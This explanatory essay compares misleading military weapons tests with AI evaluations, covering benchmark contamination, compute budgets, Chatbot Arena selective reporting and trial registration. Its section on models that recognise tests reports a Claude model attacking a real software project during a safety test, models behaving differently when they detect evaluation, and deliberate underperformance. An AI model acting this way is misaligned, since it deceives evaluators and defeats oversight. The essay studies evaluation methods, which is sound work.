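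The first test ended in May 1985 and measured the Sergeant York against its contract specifications under controlled conditions. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87 per cent. The second test ran from April to June and tried the gun in battle-like conditions for the first time. Aircraft attacked a force defended by the Sergeant York in simulated combat, and evaluators compared its losses with those of a force defended by the Vulcan, the Army's existing gun. The Sergeant York would count as effective if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36 per cent.

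The test produced 51 valid trials of half an hour each, and four groups of evaluators read the data differently:

| Evaluator | What it analysed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, minus those in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion |
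| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Pentagon test office, which Congress had created in 1983 | The same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but did not adequately protect the troops |

The last two verdicts are compatible, because a force can lose fewer vehicles than it would have with the Vulcan and still lose far too many. The Pentagon told GAO that the Army's final assessment used more and better data than its first, which may partly explain why the Army changed its mind. But Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the test office's conclusion and cancelled the gun in August 1985.

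The Army had a serious objection to the test because helicopters had hovered up to six kilometres from their targets, and the gun could reach only about four. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that the gun obviously could not hit anything at six. He also argued that Soviet pilots could not have hit their own targets from that distance in the hills and cloud of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled him because they considered attacks from six kilometres the current threat.

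Ambrose may have been right about the weather. But an enemy who knows the gun's range will stay outside it whenever he can, so its performance at an average distance isn't the most important measure. The evaluators could have made the dispute easier to settle by reporting losses at each distance, so that readers could apply their own view of how Soviet pilots would behave.

The Army also required the gun to be ready for action 90 per cent of the time, but it was ready at most 64 per cent of the time. The Army's own test agency estimated 33 per cent once it counted administrative delays and waits for support.

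The maker, Ford Aerospace, had given the Army a warranty promising to correct, at its own expense, any failure to meet the contract's specifications in the controlled test. The warranty did not cover the simulated battle. A company that buys an AI system because of a guaranteed benchmark score is in much the same position.

According to Time, the battlefield tests cost $54 million, and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns by the time it learned the result. The tests cost about 3 per cent of that amount.

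### The Bradley under fire

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries soldiers into battle. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, demanded that the Army fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. Many Army testers preferred to fire at empty vehicles or separate parts and calculate the rest with computer models. Their reasons were practical, since an empty vehicle shows in detail where the fragments went, while a burned-out one shows little and has to be replaced.

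In 1985 the Army fired ten shots at loaded Bradleys but aimed all ten to avoid the ammunition. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), the testers thought they already knew roughly what happens when a shell strikes stored ammunition and wanted to learn about less certain cases. This makes sense for improving a computer model, but it invalidates any estimate of how many soldiers would die because it removes the worst outcomes from the sample. If three in ten hits in combat would strike ammunition, the chance that ten random hits would all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

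GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the tests did not give a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability, and that the test conditions had made it look less vulnerable than it was. The Army had also tested only the cavalry version, which carries five soldiers, not the infantry version, which carries nine. Earlier investigators did not conclude that anyone had biased the shots on purpose, but GAO pointed out that experts who choose each shot by judgement can introduce a bias without noticing it, and can't easily prove that they haven't.

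To put the Bradley's damage in context, the Army fired the same weapons at a similar foreign vehicle. It could not get the right foreign ammunition in time, so it loaded the vehicle with American ammunition, which generally contained more explosive and might have reacted more violently. Test officials argued that the substitution could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots. The draft test report discussed the problem, but the report to Congress left it out, stated that the vehicle carried its full combat load, and cited the comparison as evidence that the Bradley was less vulnerable.

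For the second phase, the Army adopted a method devised by a board of the National Research Council, an independent scientific body. Testers would draw the points of impact at random from records of where weapons had hit vehicles in combat. This removed the experts' discretion, but the board warned that the 20 shots it suggested might still be too few for a reliable estimate.

The Army also planned to compare the standard Bradley with a better-protected version in 12 matched pairs of shots, and to count how many pairs each version won. GAO objected that this would detect only very large differences. By the usual statistical standard, one version would have to win at least ten of the 12 pairs. A version with a three-in-four chance of winning each pair would reach ten wins only about 39 per cent of the time, so the Army would probably have missed a substantial improvement.

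GAO separates the chance of losing a vehicle into three factors: the chance that an enemy engages it, the chance that the enemy then hits it, and the chance that the hit destroys it. Even a perfect live-fire test would measure only the last. With illustrative values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, multiplying the three gives an overall risk of 14 per cent. Speed and good tactics might reduce the first two factors, which is a fair argument for the Bradley, but that effect has to be tested. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the planned operational tests included neither a mainly armoured enemy nor helicopters.

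The live-fire tests led to changes in the Bradley. By December 1987 the Army had decided to move the ammunition because of the results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists later improvements, including extra armour, liners to protect the crew from flying debris and different fuel storage. Congress had meanwhile required such tests for new vehicles before full production, and defined a combat-ready vehicle as one carrying all the flammable and explosive materials it would normally carry.

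### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In 1983 and 1984 the Army tried to destroy a mock warhead in flight by hitting it with another missile. It launched targets from California and interceptors from Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll. Each interceptor was supposed to find the target with an infrared sensor and steer into its path. According to *The first ‘hit-to-kill’ kinetic energy interceptor missile*, an Army history by the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, the fourth attempt succeeded, the first time a missile defence had destroyed a target this way.

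A decade later, critics alleged that the Pentagon had faked the success. The suspicion mattered because the government had since spent some $30 billion on missile defence. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a GAO investigation by Spencer, Walter and colleagues, found that a deception plan had existed. The plan was meant to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American defences. It covered the first two flights, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third.

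GAO nevertheless found that the fourth test's result was genuine. Its analysis of the data showed that a collision with the interceptor, not a hidden explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The interceptor had steered by its own sensor, without a beacon on the target to guide it. Some of the deception equipment was still aboard, but it had not interfered. The deception plan had not affected the results of the first two flights either.

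GAO found that the Pentagon had increased the target's infrared visibility to give the sensor a better chance of detecting it. GAO considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test. But the Pentagon had not told Congress about the brighter target or the deception plan.

That verdict seems right for the claim that an interceptor could hit a target in space, since the collision was real however bright the target was. But the brighter target weakens the claim that the same sensor would have found a Soviet warhead, because the Soviet Union would not have made its warheads easier to see. The Pentagon could have avoided much of the later suspicion with one sentence in its report to Congress saying that the target had been made brighter. One hit in four flights is compatible with a success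 rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent.

### Test questions that a model has seen

AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so benchmark solutions can end up in the training data without anyone being dishonest. Programmers had already posted solutions to SWE-bench Verified online when developers trained later models, and a model may reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. This contamination helped persuade OpenAI to drop the benchmark.

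Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 200 of them were in a model's training data. The model solves 190 of those 200 (95 per cent) but only 150 of the other 300 (50 per cent). Its overall score is 68 per cent, but a customer with new problems should expect it to solve 50 per cent of them. A rival model that was trained on none of the tasks and solved 55 per cent of them would be the better purchase, even though its score would be 13 points lower.

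The most direct check is to write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or a lower score may only reflect a harder test. An auditor can compare the difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to an older model that could have seen neither. Changing the names and numbers in old questions also helps, although a model that has memorised a method may still apply it. Private questions stay useful for longer than public ones, provided nobody leaks them.

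### Computing budgets

A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. This is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs several models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used, up to 100 million per run. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

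The institute has made other estimates with much smaller budgets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a February 2026 estimate of how long a security task models could complete by themselves allowed 2.5 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is $25 an attempt, compared with $1,000 for 100 million tokens. Both budgets are reasonable, but a small business that can spend $25 an attempt learns little from a score that cost $1,000 an attempt. A graph of results against spending lets each reader find the result for their own budget.

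The same applies to the scaffold, so a buyer should ask for a score measured on the product as sold. A score from a more elaborate set-up should be treated as a sign of what better software might achieve.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which fired the same way whether the helicopter was Soviet or American, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. It can sometimes detect this from an invented company name or an unnaturally tidy set of files. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

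Comparing tests with real use matters most for claims about behaviour. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. The institute also told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

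An auditor can run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. If a model breaks the rules in 2 per cent of the obvious tests and 9 per cent of the disguised ones, the second figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though it may still be too low if the disguise was poor. Records of real use provide another check, where the developer can share them without compromising customers' privacy.

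A model that recognises it is being tested can also lower its measured ability by doing badly on purpose, but recognising the test can't easily raise that measurement. A model that realises it is in a simulated network may be more willing to attack, but it doesn't gain the skill to do so.

### The December 2026 cyber range result

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a result along with conditions that limit its meaning. It describes Zero Energy, a new cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people practise attack and defence). Its builders designed it like a well-protected company network, had the security design reviewed, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

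OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Since the fault was in the test equipment, 11 of 11 is a fair score for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the lost run as a failure would lower the score only to 92 per cent.

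Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main conditions clearly. Each limits the result in a different way:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | The test measured ability, not what a customer could get the public version to do |
| No active defenders | Nobody could notice the attack and stop it |
| Extra starting access, through a set-up error | The models skipped an unknown part of the work |
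| One network | Other networks may be harder or easier |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there, under these conditions, is likely above 78 per cent. But every run was on the same network. Repeating them a thousand times would make the estimate for Zero Energy very precise without showing how much results vary between networks.

The extra access probably does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress, so if it had the same access, the newer models must have contributed a great deal themselves. Only a rerun with the error corrected can establish how much the access helped.

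*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for security risks, shows how results varied in a different test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none at the top level. A model can therefore beat one hardened network every time and still fail against the best-protected systems.

The press coverage reported only some of the test conditions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentioned that the safeguards were off, but the headline gave the time of the fastest of the 12 runs. That run cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9, while the institute put the median cost at $168. Both sums are tiny for an attack on a company, so the difference hardly matters.

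The result is evidence of a large jump in ability since GPT-5.6 Sol and a reason to plan for attackers who have such a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports. This seems reasonable even though the safeguards were off during the test. Someone who downloads an openly published model can try to remove its safeguards, and in the institute's 2025 tests such models were only six to ten months behind the leaders, although the institute warns that they may not repeat the latest jump. Many small firms also have nobody watching their networks at night, so the test's lack of defenders was less artificial for them. The score of "12 out of 12" shouldn't be quoted as the chance that an attack on a watched network would succeed, because the test didn't measure that.

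### A robot on a car production line

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. A real factory is a better place to test than a laboratory, and the company called the work a proof of concept. Before expecting 96 per cent anywhere else, a reader would need to know:

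- What counted as one success. If it was one part, a box of 20 parts would come out right only 0.96²⁰, or 44 per cent, of the time. If it was a whole box of 20, the robot handled about 99.8 per cent of parts correctly.
- How many trials there were, and which ones the company left out. With 48 successes in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 86 to over 99 per cent. With 4,800 in 5,000, it would be within about half a point of 96.
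- How often a person helped, by freeing a stuck part, restarting the robot or steering it from a distance.
- Which parts it handled, and whether the developers had trained it on those parts at that workstation. A robot that has practised with one bracket for a month may do badly with a cable.
- How fast it worked, and for how long without a break. At 360 parts an hour, a 4 per cent failure rate means about 14 failures an hour, and somebody has to deal with them.
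- What a failure did. Dropping a part into a tray is cheap, but dropping it into the machinery may stop the line.
- Who counted the successes, and how well human workers did by the same rule.

If all of these questions have good answers, 96 per cent is an impressive figure for that line, but a warehouse with different goods would still have to run its own trial.

### When a test makes a model look weak

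Too little elicitation causes the opposite error, so the test understates what a model can do. In an example from MINT Research, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzles almost tripled when testers stopped deleting its notes. The mistake was harmless there, but in a test for dangerous abilities it could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a harmful task in one attempt, a tester who tries ten times will see no success about 60 per cent of the time, and may report that the model can't do it. Attackers who try a hundred times have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. They can also wait for better scaffolds, share what works and spend more on each attempt.

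A model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that doesn't know how, and an attacker may later find a way round the refusal, so the AI Security Institute switched off model safeguards for its tests on the Zero Energy range. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on that range do not prove it would fail with a larger budget or better software.

One response is to take precautions unless testing can rule a capability out. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model, and it strengthened its protections before it had a definite answer. This standard is sensible where false reassurance would be dangerous, but readers can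 easily mistake "we cannot rule it out" for a finding that the model has the ability.

A tester who wants to report that a model lacks an ability should give it the tools an attacker would have, prevent refusals, and raise the budget until performance stops improving. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the tester can conclude only that the model failed up to that budget. It also helps to have a second team try to beat the first team's result, and to publish how many hours each team spent.

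### Trials that cover the conditions of use

A good trial starts from records of the work people want done, not from the tasks that are easiest to set up. Suppose a company wants an AI system to enter invoices into its accounts. The company sorts last year's invoices into four types and draws 100 of each at random, so that nobody can favour the easy ones. Ordinary clerks then run the system with the software and budget they will have in regular use.

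| Type of invoice | Share of last year's invoices | Entered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, sent as a file | 60% | 98% |
| Scanned from paper | 25% | 85% |
| Handwritten | 10% | 55% |
| In a foreign language | 5% | 60% |

To get the overall rate, the company multiplies each success rate by its share and adds the results: 0.60 × 98 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.10 × 55 + 0.05 × 60, or about 89 per cent, give or take three points. A demonstration with only typed invoices would have given 98 per cent. A builders' merchant whose shares are 20, 30, 40 and 10 per cent can use the same table to work out that it should expect about 73 per cent without running a new trial, which it could not do from the overall rate alone.

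The company should choose a few conditions that are likely to matter and test each properly. In the Sergeant York's 51 trials, so many things varied at once that some of the Army's evaluators doubted whether the results could support a comparison. The company should run more trials where the answer is uncertain and important. The AI Security Institute has published a tool for this, called optstop, which keeps running an AI test where the estimate is still imprecise and stops where it is precise enough.

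Rare conditions need separate trials if a failure would be expensive. A random sample of 400 invoices might contain no fraudulent ones, so the company would have to add some and report those results separately. Unlike handwriting, fraud is also deliberate. If most fakes get through when sent as scans, criminals will send scans, so the company should plan on the system's detection rate for scanned fakes, however good the average is.

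## Finding the results that were not reported

Even realistic tests can mislead if the developer ran ten and published only the best two. Selective reporting means publishing favourable trials, versions or measures and leaving out the rest. Every published figure may be correct, so an auditor who checks only those figures may find nothing wrong. The auditor needs a list made before the results were known, such as a test plan, a flight schedule or an order for computing time, and must find out what happened to each item.

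The simplest form of selective reporting is leaving out trials. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that interceptors had succeeded in 88 per cent of the tests that reached the "endgame", the final approach to the target. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument*, he attributed many of the earlier failures to quality control problems that had kept the interceptor from reaching the endgame. Like the F-117's hit rate per bomb dropped, this figure leaves out every attempt that failed earlier, so it overstates the chance of stopping a warhead.

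### Seven interceptor tests

In 1992 GAO checked what officials had said about a series of missile interceptor tests. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization ran the missile defence programme that President Ronald Reagan had announced in 1983. Between 1990 and 1992 it carried out seven tests of interceptors meant to destroy missiles by colliding with them, and it claimed success in five. GAO compared the design of each test with its results and found that the organisation had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven, according to Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman* (1993). The programme's officials disputed most of this, Aviation Week (1992) reported.

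The finding does not mean that four of the tests failed, because an official can overstate one result even when the interceptor does most of what its designers wanted. The organisation didn't claim success in the other two tests, so the problem was more that it misdescribed what happened on flights than that it hid whole flights. Environment Hawaii goes further and writes that the organisation lied to Congress about at least one test. GAO's title, *Some Claims Overstated for Early Flight Tests of Interceptors*, is milder, since an overstatement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was inaccurate.

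GAO's method works for any test with a written plan. If the plan lists ten objectives and the announcement mentions four, the auditor asks about the other six.

### The sensor test of June 1997

A few years later, a single flight led to a much longer dispute. Boeing was developing a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that steers itself into a warhead in space. An attacker might release decoys along with the warhead, so the kill vehicle has to tell them apart. Boeing built an infrared sensor for this, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software.

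In June 1997 a rocket carried the sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and various decoys. The sensor recorded their infrared signals for tens of seconds and sent them to the ground, where Boeing processed them. TRW's software then extracted features from each signal, compared them with those expected for each type of object, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the mock warhead ranked first.

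GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) traces when the two companies put each result and problem in writing:

| Date | What Boeing and TRW reported |
|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | The sensor detected the targets, and the software picked out the mock warhead |
| 22 August 1997 | "Excellent" sensor performance, but also poor cooling, a noisy power supply, many false alarms and some lost data |
| 11 December 1997 | A low probability of detection, inconsistent calibration, and another object that rose in the ranking near the end |
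| 1 April 1998 | The software analysis had used only about a third of the signals |

Project office officials said the companies had told them everything at a meeting in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of it. Anyone who relied on the written reports had to wait more than seven months to learn that the software's success was based on a third of the data.

The companies gave reasons for leaving out the rest. Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. Interruptions in the data would have made the software drop all the objects and start again, so Boeing concentrated on the later, continuous signals. That is a sensible way to test whether the software can work with good data, but a kill vehicle in a real attack would have to use whatever its sensor collected.

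The omission of the last seconds is harder to explain. A team of outside scientists said that TRW had stopped using data when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing said that the signals had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for them. GAO could not confirm that this explained all the missing seconds. The April report added a few of them, and in those seconds a decoy began to rise in the ranking, although the warhead stayed first. People outside the companies could not tell from the reports what would have happened if the analysis had continued.

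TRW also changed the model that generated the expected features, which increased the warhead's lead. Engineers routinely improve software this way, but the flight that prompted the change can't also serve as an independent test of it. A Boeing engineer had also tracked the objects by hand, so the success was not fully automatic.

Boeing also chose which measures to judge the sensor by. It had set numerical requirements, but decided before the flight not to use most of them because it knew of various problems. It still reported some results in terms of those requirements. When GAO asked how a sensor with so many faults could be "excellent", Boeing answered that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data at temperatures 20 to 30 per cent above the intended level. This is a defensible use of the word, but few readers would have guessed that Boeing meant it that way.

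### What Schwartz and Postol alleged

Nira Schwartz, an engineer, joined TRW in September 1995 and helped evaluate a filter the company planned to add to the software. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter could not extract the features it needed, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims and share any money recovered. The flight took place more than a year after she sued, and she later added an allegation that TRW had misrepresented its results. According to the Fox News article *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*, TRW replied that she had lacked the security clearance to see critical data.

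Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had analysed the Patriot videos, analysed the flight himself and wrote to the White House in May 2000. GAO examined his allegations in a companion report, also called *Missile Defense* (2002).

| Allegation | What GAO established |
|---|---|
| The filter could not extract features (Schwartz) | Two reviews found that it feasibly could, but not whether it would improve the software's choices |
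| TRW left out the last seconds because the software chose a decoy (Schwartz) | Some seconds were missing without a confirmed explanation, and GAO could not tell what they contained |
| The objects showed no difference that the sensor could use (Postol) | Nobody had independently verified the companies' claim that they did |
| The companies and the programme office tampered with the data (Postol) | GAO did not set out to decide this |
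| The office cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the weakness (Postol) | Officials said they had followed an outside panel's advice to keep early interception tests simple |

The two reviews could not settle the central question. Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the project office, ran TRW's software on 48 simulated attacks, and the software met its requirements in 45. But Nichols had given the software exact descriptions of how the warhead and decoys would look, and the simulated attacks were simpler than the set of objects on the flight. Nichols never ran the software on the flight data, although its engineers told GAO that they could do so within two weeks of getting all the information they needed.

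The outside scientists, known as the Phase One Engineering Team, did use flight data. They rebuilt the critical parts of the software and got essentially the same result as TRW. But they started from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, the same third of the total. A reviewer who starts from selected data can catch an error in the calculation but can't see what was left out. One team member defended the choice by saying that Schwartz had not accused anyone of tampering with the raw data. That would justify trusting the recorded signals, but not leaving two thirds of them unexamined.

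GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* went further and said the flight had shown that the kill vehicle could not distinguish the warhead from decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) similarly says that the 1997 test and a 1998 test of a rival sensor found some objects indistinguishable from the warhead. This may be true, but GAO had not established it.

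The same paper adds that later interception tests used decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead. Even if the officials' explanation is correct, hits in those tests are poor evidence that the system can deal with realistic decoys.

### The dispute inside GAO

GAO's main finding was that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the flight's key results and limitations to the project office. Subrata Ghoshroy, an analyst on the audit, later attacked this conclusion in a letter to Congressman Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had requested the audit. Ghoshroy (2005) wrote that GAO had replaced the original question. Berman had asked whether TRW or others had falsified or covered up test data, but the published report addressed whether the companies had disclosed the key results. Ghoshroy also believed that the meeting in late August 1997 had probably never happened.

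GAO (2006) stood by the report. It replied that it had relied mainly on the written disclosures, that three internal reviews had not substantiated Ghoshroy's allegations, and that he had signed off on the report. Ghoshroy says he had little choice. But GAO confirmed that it had changed the question, because its policy was not to rule on matters before a court, and admitted that it had not communicated the change clearly. It thought in hindsight that it should not have accepted the request. It added that it had come across no concrete evidence that the companies had intentionally hidden key results.

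The changed question matters more than the disputed meeting, because companies can disclose every limitation of a test and still make a false claim about what it showed. The Justice Department's decision in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit did not settle whether the claim was true, since it relied mainly on the two incomplete reviews. It is established that the companies reported a success based on about a third of the signals and took months to disclose this in writing. Deliberate deception remains an allegation, and nobody has publicly shown whether the software would have picked out the warhead using all the usable data.

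### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Selection can inflate a score even when nobody discards any data. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of an AI model, all with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so luck typically moves it about that far up or down. The developer measures all 27 versions and publishes the highest score.

The chance that any one score is less than 19.5 points too high is about 97.4 per cent. The chance that all 27 scores are is 0.974²⁷, or about a half, so there is about an even chance that the best score is at least 19.5 points too high. The average error in the best score is slightly larger, at 20 points, because rare extreme cases pull it up, so the developer would expect to publish a score of about 1,320.

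| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

The first few versions add most of the excess, so limiting each developer to ten would still leave three quarters of the excess that 27 versions produce. Running four times as many trials on each version helps more, because it halves the standard error and therefore the excess.

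The developer can remove the bias by testing the winner again on new trials and publishing only the new score. Choosing the winner for its high first score favored lucky results, but the new trials played no part in that choice, so their score is as likely to be too low as too high. The expected score returns to 1,300, still with a standard error of 10 points. The developer must publish the new score whatever it is, because repeating the test until the score looks good would bring the bias back.

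Mixing old and new trials removes only part of the bias. If the first round makes up half of the combined data, half the excess (10 points) remains.

In practice the versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly a real improvement. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation of the same size. The highest of 27 measured scores will be about 28 points above the average. On average, half of that is quality and half is luck, so the chosen version is about 14 points better than average and its measured score overstates it by another 14. The developer was right to test many versions, but should not publish the score used to choose among them.

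### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53 per cent. If a model wins around half its comparisons, a rating based on about 1,200 votes has a standard error of about 10 points. The 20-point excess therefore corresponds to a small difference in quality, but the leading models are often separated by less.

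Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under code names, and they did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions there between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers identified many of the code-named models by asking the models which company had made them. This method can misidentify models, so the count of 27 may not be exact.

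They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings 17 points apart. With a standard error of 10 points for each rating, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly a quarter of such pairs. In a simulation, they found that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. Luck alone would add only 15 points with a standard error of 10, so the gain must depend mostly on real differences between versions or on much noisier scores.

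The site's operators rejected much of the paper. Ion Stoica, a co-founder, said it contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators argued that every developer could submit models for testing, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also thought it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed some of the paper's numbers and said Google had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model before release.

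The operators were partly right about the simulation, because a developer who finds a better version deserves a higher rating. But equal access doesn't remove the bias. If every developer tested 27 versions, all the scores would be inflated by about the same amount and the ranking would stay largely the same. A developer who tests 27 versions while another tests one gets an advantage that has nothing to do with quality. The operators may also be right that nobody needs the scores of abandoned models, but readers do need to know how many models were abandoned, since that number and the standard error are enough to estimate how much the published score is likely to be inflated.

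The Llama 4 release also involved a different kind of selection. In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned, but the version people could download was a different one. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd. Meta denied that it had trained its models on test questions and said that it routinely experimented with custom versions.

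Luck among 27 versions probably explains little of that fall, since Meta had tuned the experimental version for the kind of conversation voters were judging. As with o3, the score may have been accurate for the version tested, so more votes could not correct the error without a test of the released model. The operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that its interpretation of their policy was not what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred, and said they were changing their rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

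A stricter rule would start a released model's vote count from zero. If the site instead kept 1,200 votes from the private round and added 2,000 new ones, an initial excess of 20 points would shrink to 7.5 points (20 × 1,200 ÷ 3,200). That may be tolerable if the site labels the score provisional until enough new votes arrive.

### Registering trials in advance

Medicine has dealt with selective reporting for much longer. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If the drug does nothing, and each of ten independent outcomes has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To prevent researchers from choosing the outcome afterwards, many journals and governments now require them to register a trial publicly and name its primary outcome, the one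 that decides whether the treatment worked.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease and related conditions, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8 per cent) did. The American register of clinical trials opened in 2000, and all of the later trials were registered in advance, while none of the earlier ones were.

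Luck can hardly explain so large a difference. Kaplan and Irvin also checked two other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with another active treatment, which is harder to beat than a placebo, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. However, 12 of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 per cent) could have claimed success, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

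The match is suggestive, but this is a before-and-after comparison. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may already have found the treatments with large benefits. Journals had adopted stricter standards for reporting trials. Large trials also take years, so some of those published soon after 2000 must have begun before the register opened. Registration probably explains only part of the 49-percentage-point fall.

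A register also achieves little unless someone compares it with the published results. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The other 58 had left out planned outcomes, added new ones without saying so, or both. The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58, but fewer than half of the letters were published.

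### A register of AI evaluations

A register for AI tests would need more detail than a medical one, because developers can change many parts of an AI test quickly and cheaply.

| Entry made before the test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and the number of versions already tried on these tasks | Publishing the luckiest of many versions |
| Scaffold, reasoning setting and computing budget | Changing the set-up until the score looks good |
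| Version of the task set, and the rules for excluding a task | Dropping failed tasks afterwards |
| Main measure and success criterion | Choosing the most flattering measure |
| Number of runs and the rule for stopping | Stopping after a lucky run |
| Date by which the result will appear | Burying a bad result |

After the test, the developer would add the result, or explain why there is none, and mark every departure from the plan. A departure can be honest. If TRW had registered its plan to analyse the whole flight, it could still have left out the seconds when the temperature fluctuated, but it would have had to say so on the first day instead of the following April.

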